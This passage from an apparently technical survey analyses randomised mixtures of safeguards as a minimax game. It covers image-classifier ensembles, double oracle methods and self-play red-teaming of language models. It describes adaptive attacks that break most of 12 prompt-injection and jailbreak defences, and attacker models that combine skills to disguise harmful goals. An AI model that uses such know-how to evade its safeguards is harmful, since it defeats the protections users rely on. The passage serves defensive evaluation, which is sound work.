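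These classifiers had no special defences, so the figures are weak evidence of what a good mixture could achieve. A more lasting result is Perdomo and Singer's proof that finding the exact worst attack is NP-hard once the number of classifiers can grow, even for classifiers with straight boundaries. This means that no known method is fast in every case. For neural networks they use an approximate search, which is not guaranteed to find the worst attack.

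### The gain that disappeared

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) rebuilt mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and tested them with an attack designed for random draws. These are the robust accuracies when each pixel can change by only a small amount, with a limit half as large for ImageNet as for the other two datasets.

| Photos | Single trained network | Mixture, earlier attack | Mixture, new attack |
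| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixture did worse than the single network in all 16 reported combinations of network, photo collection and type of limit. Under the new attack, the best policy was to use the first network every time.

In the earlier evaluation, Pinot and colleagues gave the attack the exact probabilities and adapted it to the mixture. But Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this kind of search can fail to find a damaging change even when one exists. Running the old attack with ten random restarts didn't help either, and left robust accuracy at 62.95%. A developer who ran hedge with that search would have got an upper limit on the loss that was too low.

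Another test used three networks trained to have different weaknesses. An attack tuned to one network defeated it completely but left each of the others about 87% accurate. With only those three attacks in the loss table, an even draw among the networks would appear to keep about 58% accuracy, the average of 0%, 87% and 87%. The earlier attack on the mixture cut its accuracy to 43.36%, and the new one cut it to 14.88%. Even if attacks on one defence rarely work on another, a different attack may defeat most of them together.

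These results don't contradict the theorem about mixtures, which assumes that the second classifier is an exact best reply and that the attacker incurs a penalty. Neither assumption held in these tests.

### The condition for a useful draw

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when drawing between two classifiers helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under the worst attack on each. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same change. A draw does better than the best single classifier exactly when

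s > |e₁ − e₂|.

The best draw is then always even, and its error rate is (e₁ + e₂ − s)/2. The gain comes from the inputs counted in s, where the attacker has to guess which classifier will handle the input and is wrong half the time.

The formula applies equally to two filters that always make the same decision on the same text, if attackers choose the best prompt for each harmful goal separately. Suppose attackers can get past one filter on 40% of goals and past the other on 50%, and on 30% of goals they can get past either but never both with one prompt. An even draw then has a breach rate of (0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 30%, compared with 40% for the better filter. (The best mixture of A and B was uneven because each attack strategy there had a fixed success rate over all requests, and the attacker couldn't switch strategy from one goal to the next.)

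The theory also explains the failure of the 2020 method. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that its second network had no robustness, so e₂ = 1. They also prove that randomising between two classifiers can't bring the error rate below half the larger of their two rates unless one classifier is already below that on its own. Half of e₂ is 50%, and the first network's error rate in the CIFAR-10 test was at least 54%, so the pair's accuracy under attack could be at most 50%, not the 61.10% measured with the earlier attack.

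They then trained networks that were all fairly robust, and computed the probabilities with an update similar to the first algorithm of Meunier and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, drawing at random among five small networks gave 47.35% robust accuracy, compared with 41.99% for one. Across three kinds of network and two photo collections, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. They measured these gains with the 2022 attack, the test that the earlier mixtures failed, but a better attack could still reduce them.

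Much of the benefit came from having several good networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five networks independently, without trying to make them complement each other, and these reached 45.77% on the same test.

A random draw also saved computing. Drawing one of four small networks at random for each photo gave 46.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging the outputs of a separate set of four, trained to work together, gave 46.34%. The draw used a quarter of the computing because it ran only one network per photo. This supports the budget argument for mixtures, at least where the alternative is averaging rather than a stack.

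### Seven defences in one table

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues came closest to the full procedure of filling in a table, solving it and testing the mixture in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). They first measured how often an attack tuned to one defence fooled another. Across nine defences on CIFAR-10, this happened on 21.62% of photos on average. The rate ranged from under 1% to almost 96%, with the highest between two versions of the same defence.

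For the game itself they used seven of these defences:

- two that apply random transformations to the photo
- two adversarially trained networks of different designs
- two spiking networks, which compute with discrete pulses
- one that deliberately attacks the photo using one network before another classifies it.

The table for single draws has 49 attacks. Seven target one defence each, and the rest target pairs of defences, with two versions of the attack for each pair. The table for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 4 defences and 16 attacks.

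A linear program then found the minimax probabilities. On CIFAR-10 it gave 36.5% to an adversarially trained network, the strongest single defence. It also gave 27% to a spiking network, even though at least one attack defeated that network on every photo. The attacks that defeat the spiking network do little damage to the adversarially trained networks, and the spiking network holds up fairly well against the attacks that damage those networks most. A developer who dropped every safeguard with a terrible worst case could therefore lose a useful part of the mixture.

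Here are the lowest robust accuracies under any listed attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single defence | 45.0% | 11.0% |
| One drawn with equal probabilities | 51.6% | 18.3% |
| One drawn with minimax probabilities | 56.4% | 22.4% |
| Best voting version, minimax probabilities | 62.9% | 24.5% |
| Best version with voting and rejection, equal probabilities | 71.2% | 49.4% |
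| Best version with voting and rejection, minimax probabilities | 82.3% | 57.4% |

In the voting versions, the system draws a group of defences and combines their answers. With rejection, it labels a photo as attacked if two or more answers tie for the most votes.

Rathbun and colleagues report improvements of 37.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 45.65 on Tiny ImageNet, both for the versions with rejection. The accuracies they report give 46.4 points for Tiny ImageNet, and their conclusion swaps the figures for the two datasets. Drawing one defence at a time gained 11.4 points on each dataset. Drawing with equal probabilities accounts for more than half of that gain, and using the linear program to set the probabilities added 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet.

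Like a filter that blocks too much, rejection turns away some legitimate inputs. On CIFAR-10, the best voting version classified 93.7% of unaltered photos correctly, while the version with rejection managed only 82.9%. Single draws were right on about 86% of unaltered photos, compared with 82% for the strongest single defence.

The predictions held up on new photos. Rathbun and colleagues built the table from 800 photos per attack and tested the mixture on 200 others. In one of the voting versions, expected and measured robustness differed by only 1.73% on average across different sample sizes. Running the defences on the attacked photos and solving the largest version took 2.9 hours on one desktop computer. Working out how each group would vote and solving the linear program took only about five minutes of that time.

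But the test on new photos used the same attacks as before. No attack in the table targets more than two defences, and Rathbun and colleagues found that their combined attack worked poorly against three. They didn't try the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag had published five months earlier, or any other attack aimed at the finished mixture. The 56.4% is therefore a sound estimate for the listed attacks, but an attack designed for this mixture might succeed much more often. The three networks that fell from 43% to 15% had also looked safe from each other's attacks.

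### Random draws among language-model safeguards

Language-model defences often use randomness within a single safeguard rather than to choose among safeguards. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a method that randomly changes some characters in each copy of the prompt, like the perturbation aggregator in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. The changes are meant to disrupt attacks that stop working when a few characters change. Such a method is a single row in the loss table because it applies the same random procedure to every request.

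Wang and colleagues, Luo and Han, and Alotaibi and Ahmed all tested language-model safeguards in fixed set-ups, without drawing a safeguard at random or computing minimax probabilities. A mixture would cut the worst breach rate in Luo and Han's Vicuna results from 43% to 27%, but the 27% is calculated from their table rather than measured in a test. The image experiments are a reason to doubt that a real mixture would do as well.

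Mixing could work better or worse for language than for images. Image attackers in these studies were allowed to make only tiny changes, while someone writing a prompt can write anything. That freedom makes it more likely that a single prompt gets past both safeguards, in which case choosing between them at random doesn't help. But the image attackers knew every detail of the networks, an advantage that people attacking a commercial chatbot usually lack.

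A direct test would tell red-teamers the probabilities but not the draws, and let them design attacks against the mixture itself. It would compare the mixture with the best single safeguard, a draw with equal probabilities and, for filters, a stack. By a standard sample-size calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 43% to 27% requires about 140 harmful goals per set-up for each attack. If the true gain is closer to the one that remained in the image tests, say a fall from 50% to 46%, it requires about 2,400. Using the same goals for every set-up would reduce these numbers, but a test with 100 goals would probably still miss the smaller gain.

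## Attacks missing from the list

The image mixtures failed against an attack that their designers hadn't put in the table. In the running example, suppose someone discovers attack 3, which beats each safeguard 90% of the time. Any mixture of the two would also fail against it 90% of the time.

| Safeguard policy | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
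| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A one third, B two thirds | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.9 |

If the developer uses A with probability p, the expected loss to attack 3 is 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 whatever p is, so the value of the game rises from 0.367 to 0.9. The hedge run that stopped early, after 116 rounds, certified that the average mixture would lose at most 0.377. That certificate is still correct for attacks 1 and 2, but it does not cover attack 3.

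The old mixture is still minimax because every mixture now has a worst case of 0.9. Using A every time is minimax too. The epsilon guarantee still holds, but it is worthless here because ε only measures the distance from the best mixture, whose worst case is also 0.9.

The developer can partly repair the damage from other missing attacks. Suppose the missing attack is attack 4, which beats A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. The old mixture loses 0.633 to it. Using A with probability 0.54 would limit the loss to 0.469 against attacks 1, 2 and 4, so the developer gains a lot by adding the attack to the table and solving again, which the next section covers.

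### Infinitely many attacks are allowed

Hedge can be used even if there are infinitely many possible prompts, as long as the number of safeguards is finite and the search finds the worst attack. In the Bangladesh application of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, for example, the unknown is how a policy's effect depends on 13 characteristics of a place, and it can be any function that doesn't change too steeply.

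The number of attacks doesn't matter because hedge uses only an attack's loss against each safeguard. With two safeguards, every conceivable attack can be plotted as a point in a square. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues cite a 1954 result by the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, which implies that the attacker's best mixture never needs more attacks than there are safeguards. For a developer with eight safeguards, a table with the right eight attacks would have the same value as the full game, but identifying those attacks is hard. In the table above, attack 3 is enough by itself.

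Multiplicative weights keeps a weight for every option, so it can't work for a developer with an astronomical number of safeguards. The same problem arises in the debates between two AI systems that Hazan discusses in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, where each side chooses among something like 2^1000 possible texts. Even with a perfect best-response search, an efficient algorithm choosing among N options can still have regret on the order of √N, according to a proof cited by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They get around this with a search that includes random noise. A developer with eight safeguards needs only eight weights. In that case the attacker is the one with an astronomical number of options, so the difficulty is in searching for the worst-case attack.

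Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find the worst case in one of their statistical problems by solving a few single-variable maximisations. There is no such shortcut for free-form prompts, so a developer has to search for the worst case with a human or automated red team.

### The price of an imperfect search

Suppose the search always returns an attack whose expected loss is within δ of the worst. (In the section on loss tables, δ instead meant the measurement error in a cell.) Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that the usual number of rounds then gives a mixture that is (ε + δ)-minimax.

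The proof for an exact search needs only one change. The regret bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including the ones that an imperfect search returns, so the average loss to those attacks is at most v + ε. In each round, the true worst-case loss is at most δ above the loss to the attack found. The worst-case loss of the average mixture is therefore at most

v + ε + δ.

If the shortfall varies from round to round, the same argument works with its average in place of δ. A bad search failure in one round out of a thousand barely changes that average, but an attack that the search always misses adds to the shortfall in every round. In the running example, a search limited to attacks 1 and 2 records an average loss of about 0.37 when the true worst case is 0.9, so its average shortfall is about 0.53. Running hedge for longer reduces ε but not this shortfall.

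### Why a red team can't supply δ

To use this result, the developer needs a number for δ, the gap between the success rates of the worst attack and the best one found. Suppose a red team's best attack succeeds 37% of the time against the mixture. The worst attack then succeeds at least 37% of the time. But limiting δ requires an upper limit on the worst attack's success rate, which is what the developer wanted in the first place. Without further information, the only upper limit available is 1, so δ could be as large as 0.63. Another month of red-teaming might raise the 37%, but the upper limit would still be 1.

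The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low. It adds that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

A clean result is still evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the system is acceptably safe. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

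(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed list of prompts is far less informative about rare harms. If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing harm from the unsafe system and a 0.05% chance from the safe one, the developer needs about 4,400 clean prompts for the same effect. A campaign with q₁ = q₀ = 0.9 provides no evidence when it fails, because it was equally likely to fail against either system.

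For a missing attack, q₀ is 0 because a red team can't find an attack that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a devastating attack exists, and the red team finds none. The probability that one exists falls to 9% if the team had a 90% chance of finding the attack if it existed, but only to 41% if the team had a 30% chance. The developer's conclusion therefore depends on how likely the team was to find an attack that nobody has seen.

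A developer could estimate this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones. Repeating the campaign helps only if the campaigns are roughly independent, and teams that learned from the same published attacks may share a blind spot. Even a good estimate gives only a probability that the attack list is complete, but the theorem needs a limit on δ.

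### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Published attack lists have turned out to be badly incomplete. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Many of the original tests had used fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing. They also ran an online contest with over 500 human participants.

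| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

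MetaSecAlign's figures show how leaving out an attack can distort a loss table. The reported success rate of a standard set of fixed attacks against it was 2%, so a developer who used that set as the table's columns would have entered 0.02 and given the defence a lot of weight. A column for the adaptive attack would have contained 0.96.

The contest also gives a rough idea of how much an automated search can miss. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer relying on that search alone would have found no successful attack in nearly a third of the cases that people could break.

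Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider, for instance in an email, turns an AI system against its user. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly for stopping users from getting harmful answers, and they did no better than the rest. Because the attacks had no tight computing limit, the figures show whether an attacker can break a defence but give little indication of how many real attackers would.

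Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, with whichever attack they expected to work best against it. Their results therefore show that the original attack lists were incomplete, but not that an optimal mixture would fail. If each attack succeeded 95% of the time against its own target and never against the other 11 defences, choosing uniformly at random among the 12 would cut each attack's success rate to about 8%. If one attack worked against all of them, randomising wouldn't lower its success rate.

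Defences of at least one type seem to be vulnerable to some of the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without defences that add instructions to the prompt. An attack that succeeds as though such a defence weren't there will probably succeed against similar defences too. Nasr and colleagues also say that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks.

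The MELON result is evidence about how much it helps to keep the draw secret. Attackers with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95% of the time, and an automated search with no description of it succeeded 76% of the time. However, that search could practise on the defence, and an attacker facing a fresh draw at each attempt would get less consistent feedback.

### Attacks built from combined skills

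Even a finite set of attacks can be too large to cover. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who disguises a harmful goal by combining k skills from a larger set. A skill is any way of presenting a request that might hide its purpose. With 30 skills there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three.

The defender has a fixed amount of effort, c, to divide among all the pairings of a goal with a combination of skills. The effort spent on a pairing is the probability of stopping it, up to a maximum of 1. Let N be the number of combinations and p_max the share of attacks that pursue the most common goal. The value of the game, here the attacker's success rate when both sides play optimally, is

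1 − (c/N) × p_max.

For any goal, the attacker picks the combination that the defender covers least, so the defender should spread the effort for that goal evenly over all N combinations. Putting all the effort into one goal gives each combination a coverage of c/N. The benefit is proportional to how common the goal is, so the defender does best by putting all the effort into the most common one.

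The formula assumes that:

- c is at most N
- effort against one combination gives no protection against any other
- any request that gets past the defence is a complete success for the attacker
- the attacker always finds the weakest combination.

Here is an example with 30 skills, c = 30, and half of all attacks pursuing the same goal.

| Skills combined | Combinations | Coverage of the most common goal | Attacker's success rate |
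| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 435 | 6.9% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The budget that fully protects one goal against single skills is almost useless against sets of three. To protect against those sets, the defender would have to increase the budget in proportion to N.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that protection doesn't carry over between combinations, which is too pessimistic for real safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested a practical version of their attacker against GPT-3.5 with a filter. The share of attempts that got at least somewhat useful answers past the defences rose from 20% with two skills available to 31% with five and 45% with ten. Mixing two skills at a time raised it only to 50%. If the formula held exactly, 45% for ten single skills would imply 88% for the 45 possible pairs. The comparison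 is rough, since combining skills can also make the answers less useful, but it suggests that the defences carried over to many combinations that nobody had specifically prepared for.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues relax the assumptions. If answers become less useful as the disguise gets more elaborate, and eventually useless, some finite number of skills is best for the attacker. In the example above, if each skill after the first made the answer 10% less useful, the attacker would do best with two. A red team could then concentrate on moderately complicated attacks.

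The appendix also allows effort spent on one combination to protect others. It limits how much help each combination can get from effort spent on all the others, but not how many combinations the same effort can help. A single filter that recognised a goal under every disguise would stay within this limit, and N would no longer matter. So the model's bleak conclusion depends on how well safeguards generalise, which the appendix leaves open.

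Wu and colleagues also propose deceiving the attacker. The system appears to give in to one combination but returns a harmless, useless answer, so the attacker concentrates on a fake weakness. The defender then has to cover only that combination for each goal, and the formula no longer depends on N. But the proof requires the attacker to keep believing in the fake weakness, and an attacker who can check whether the answer works may soon stop believing in it.

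### Restricting the attacks

Another option is to limit the guarantee to a class of attacks small or simple enough to search reliably. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for all prompts that differ from a given one in a limited number of places. The system combines the model's responses to many copies of the prompt, each with random parts removed. In tests on Llama-3, it cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, because that changes more places than the limit allows.

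Some certificates also depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier method, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a probabilistic certificate based on how success rates fall for known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new attack's success rate might fall more slowly.

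Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, made an exact worst-case search possible by searching a classifier's internal representations of prompts instead of the prompts themselves. They took 10,000 known toxic texts, recorded the list of numbers that represents each one just before the classifier's last step, and drew a box around all the lists. The last step computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a list, and a higher sum means a higher toxicity score. The lowest score in the box is therefore at a corner, which a program finds by taking the smallest value of every number with a positive weight and the largest value of every number with a negative weight. If that corner scores above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box.

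All three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained failed this test, including one that labelled 98.5% of a 200-item test set correctly. They failed partly because some of the known toxic texts already scored far below the threshold. A looser version of the test, which models the toxic texts as a probability distribution, certified between 55% and 90% of that distribution at the standard threshold. These percentages are averages over the distribution, so they don't describe the risk from an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately.

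Passing the exact test would also have left large gaps. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for checking, and the box covers only the kinds of harm in the collection. It may also include points that no actual prompt can reach, so a classifier could fail the test without having a weakness that an attacker could use.

Certifying each safeguard separately also wouldn't show that mixing helps. It would give an upper limit on each safeguard's worst loss, and the section on loss tables showed that a mixture can never beat the best single safeguard when judged by those limits alone. To certify a gain from mixing, the developer needs a limit on the losses that a single prompt can cause across all the safeguards.

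Real attackers have no reason to stay inside any given class unless the system forces them to. If a service accepts only choices from a fixed menu, its developers can list and test every possible input. A chatbot that refused every message outside a certified class would be safer against unknown attacks, but it would probably turn away too many harmless users to be worthwhile.

### Capping reliance on one safeguard

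A developer who expects some attacks to be missing can also avoid relying too heavily on any one safeguard. Balcan, Blum and Chen (2018), in *Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems*, study mixtures in which no option's probability may exceed a cap. In one of their examples, a courier with valuable documents wants a short journey but also wants to be hard to rob, and so takes no route more than, say, 10% of the time.

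Their algorithm adds a step to each round of a close relative of hedge. Whenever the update pushes an option's probability above the cap, the algorithm replaces the mixture with the closest one that respects it. With n options, a cap of h and an exact search, the average mixture after T rounds has a worst-case loss within

2√(ln(nh)/T)

of the best that any capped mixture can achieve. With eight safeguards and a cap of 25%, a margin of 0.05 takes 1,110 rounds, compared with 3,328 by the same formula without a cap. The cap saves rounds because it keeps the mixture closer to the even split where the algorithm starts.

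With a 25% cap on each safeguard's weight, an attack missing from the list that always beats one safeguard and never beats the others succeeds at most 25% of the time. If it always beats two of them, it succeeds at most 50% of the time. Without a cap, the mixture might put 90% of its weight on the safeguard with the unknown flaw.

How much a cap raises the value depends on how unequal the safeguards are. Balcan and colleagues give an extreme case in which one option never loses and all the others always lose. The value is then 0 without a cap and 1 − h with a cap of h, or 0.75 for a cap of 25%. They also prove that the increase is usually small in large tables of random numbers, at most on the order of √(ln n/n). For eight safeguards that expression is 0.51 before multiplying by the unknown constant, so the theorem doesn't show that the increase would be small. Real safeguards also differ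 in quality much more systematically than the rows of a random table.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Vicuna, mixing the guard classifier (81%) with the refusal prompt (19%) gave a worst-case breach rate of about 0.17 across their two attacks. A 50% cap would double that rate to 0.34, because at least half of the requests would have to go to safeguards that the search attack beats at least 65% of the time. A developer would be accepting more breaches from known attacks in exchange for protection against an unknown flaw in the classifier.

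Balcan and colleagues decided against adding imaginary attacks to the table to represent unknown flaws, because these columns would dominate the value of the game. Each safeguard would have one attack that always beats it and never beats the others. In the running example, these attacks would force an equal chance of drawing A or B and raise the value to 0.5, regardless of the measured losses.

A cap of 60% in the running example means using A at least 40% of the time. The worst case for attacks 1 and 2 rises from 0.367 to 0.4. In return, the loss to attack 4, which mostly beats B, falls from 0.633 to 0.58. But the loss to attack 3 is still 0.9, as it is for any mixture of A and B.

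A cap is therefore useful only if the safeguards have different flaws. Alotaibi and Ahmed's improbable-text filter and early-layer probe, for example, failed on the same prompts in their shared test, so moving weight between them would not have changed the result. To reduce the loss to attack 3, the developer needs a safeguard that stops that attack.

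## Updating the mixture as new attacks are found

When a red team finds an attack like attack 4, the developer can add it to the table and solve again. In the example, this cut the worst-case loss from 0.633 to 0.469. Developers can also train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that each keeps improving, or adjust the probabilities using the results of live requests. The three approaches differ greatly in the guarantees they give and the information they need.

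### Solving again with a longer list

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted a robot to cross a building without being seen by an opponent's hidden sensors. There were too many possible routes and sensor positions to write out the whole table, so they built it up as they went. Their double oracle method works like this for safeguards:

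1. Start with one safeguard policy and one attack.
2. Solve this small table exactly, which gives a mixture for each side.
3. Search all the safeguard policies for the one that loses least to the attacker's mixture, and add it.
4. Search all the attacks for the one that does most damage to the developer's mixture, and add it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither search finds anything new.

Each round also gives bounds on the value of the full game, like those used to stop hedge early. The loss from step 3 is the lower bound, and the loss from step 4 is the upper bound. The developer can stop once the two are within ε of each other.

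Here is the method on policies A and B and attacks 1, 2 and 4, starting from A and attack 1.

| Round | Table so far | Developer's mixture | Limits on the value | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A; attack 1 | A always | 0.1 to 0.7 | Attack 2 |
| 2 | A; attacks 1, 2 | A always | 0.2 to 0.7 | B |
| 3 | A, B; attacks 1, 2 | A 33%, B 67% | 0.367 to 0.633 | Attack 4 |
| 4 | A, B; attacks 1, 2, 4 | A 54%, B 46% | 0.469 to 0.469 | Nothing |

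A developer with eight ready-made safeguards can put all eight in the table at the start and skip step 3. Step 3 is useful when the developer can make new safeguards to order, for example by training a filter on the attacker's current mixture. As with hedge, both limits depend on perfect searches.

### How long the search can take

The method must end if there are finitely many safeguards and attacks, because every round before the last adds at least one of them to the table. But McMahan and colleagues warn that it might add all of them, and would then be slower than solving the full table directly.

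The method also stops eventually when infinitely many attacks are possible, if the developer has a fixed list of safeguards and stops at a gap of ε. Each new attack does more than ε better against the current mixture than any attack already in the table. It must therefore differ from each earlier attack by more than ε in the loss it causes against at least one safeguard, and only finitely many attacks can differ from one another by that much. For eight safeguards and ε = 0.05, however, this upper bound is 20⁸ attacks, or about 26 billion, whereas hedge guarantees the same ε after 1,664 searches.

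*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games in which the double oracle method is this slow. In one, each player picks a number, and the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply is never more than one above the highest number in the table, so the method climbs one step at a time towards the only equilibrium, where both players pick the highest number allowed. If each player builds the number from 20 yes-or-no choices, there are about a million numbers, and the method needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average from a random start. An arms race would be similarly slow if each new attack only just beat the current safeguards.

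In practice the double oracle method is usually fast. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play even in enormous games. McMahan and colleagues needed between 14 and 47 rounds on their robot problems. On the largest problem they also solved directly, the double oracle method took 18 seconds, while linear programming took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer was short of memory. But they had a fast, exact search for the robot's best route, and nobody has one for jailbreaks.

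### Keeping what hedge has learned

When a new attack is found, a developer who uses hedge can either keep the current weights and let the search return the new attack from then on, or start again from equal weights. Keeping the weights is quick if the new solution is close to the old one, but it can be slow if the new attack requires a safeguard whose weight is now close to zero. With two safeguards and ε = 0.05, the guarantee needs 555 rounds from a fresh start, but 11,053 from the old weights if the safeguard now needed has a weight of one in a million. Starting again is safer, and it takes little computation if the losses are already in a stored table.

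A new safeguard has no record from which hedge can set its weight. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) runs hedge's update on the current list of options and resets them all to equal weight whenever the list grows. Its average regret is on the order of √(k ln k/T), where k is the number of options it ends up using, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. In almost all the games tested, it got closer to equilibrium than the original double oracle method.

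*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids the restart. Expected loss is linear in the opponent's mixture, so a new option's total loss over all past rounds is its loss against the opponent's average mixture, multiplied by the number of rounds. One evaluation is therefore enough to give the new option the weight it would have if it had been included from the beginning. In the paper's example, two options have weights of 2 and 1, and the new option gets a weight of 3. It gets half the probability and the others keep their ratio of two to one, whereas a restart would give each option a third.

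The resulting bound is on the order of √(k/T), which removes the logarithm. It requires exact losses and a limit on the total disruption from new options, a condition that Wang and colleagues support with measurements but don't prove. The updating method makes the calculation faster, but the bound covers only the options found so far, and the developer still depends on the search to find the attacks.

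### Training attackers and defenders against each other

A developer can train a model to produce new attacks instead of searching for each one separately. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a request to get past the defences, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, and other models score the result. Some requests are harmless, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

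Their theorem is about a simplified game in which each of the defender's answers scores between −1 and 1, and a score of at least 0 counts as safe. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. Because the defender could always refuse, its expected score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt gave it a negative expected score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two sides wouldn't have been at equilibrium.

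*MAGIC* criticises this guarantee for holding only on average. A defender that answers a prompt safely 80% of the time, scoring 0.5, and harmfully 20% of the time, scoring −1, averages 0.2 and so meets the guarantee. At a Nash equilibrium, this can happen only with prompts that the attacker never sends. The defender has no reason to answer those as well as possible, even though real users might send them.

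*MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Suppose every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. A defender that ever gave a response scoring below 0 could improve by switching to the fallback. So at this equilibrium, every response the defender might give is safe, not just safe on average.

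Both theorems define safety by the scoring model's output, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the model scores it as safe. They also describe an equilibrium without showing that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues call reaching an exact equilibrium challenging in practice, and *MAGIC* calls it generally intractable for large language models.

The training helps. On one set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was 36.5% originally, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after *MAGIC*. Attacks that were not part of the training succeeded far more often. The strongest of five established automated attacks succeeded on 54.7% of goals against the *MAGIC* defender, down from 75%. X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack that dominated the first loss table, succeeded on 85.4%, down from 94.9%, counting a goal as a success if any of ten strategies worked.

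### Why a flat training curve doesn't prove equilibrium

*MAGIC* reports that its attackers and defenders gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium, based on tests that paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training. But at the equilibrium in its theorem, no prompt gets a harmful answer, so the automated attacks that succeed half the time are evidence that training did not reach it. A different model judged those attacks, which might explain some of the discrepancy. A simpler explanation for the stabilisation is that the trained attacker had stopped finding new attacks.

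A curve can also level off while the two sides cycle through the same choices. In the running example, suppose each side in turn switches to its best reply to the other's latest choice. The developer's loss goes from 0.7 (attack 2 on A) to 0.2 (attack 2 on B), 0.5 (attack 1 on B), 0.1 (attack 1 on A), and back to 0.7. The average loss over each cycle is 0.375, close to the game's value of 0.367. Yet the developer is always using a single safeguard, with a worst-case loss of 0.7 for A or 0.5 for B.

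*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports results in enough detail to check for this. FORK is a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes and explains any rejection in a message, which the attacker reads. The guardrail and the attacker both learn by revising written lists of lessons, with no change to the underlying models. Training took place in simulated settings and used 65 pairs of goals, each with one harmful goal and one harmless goal.

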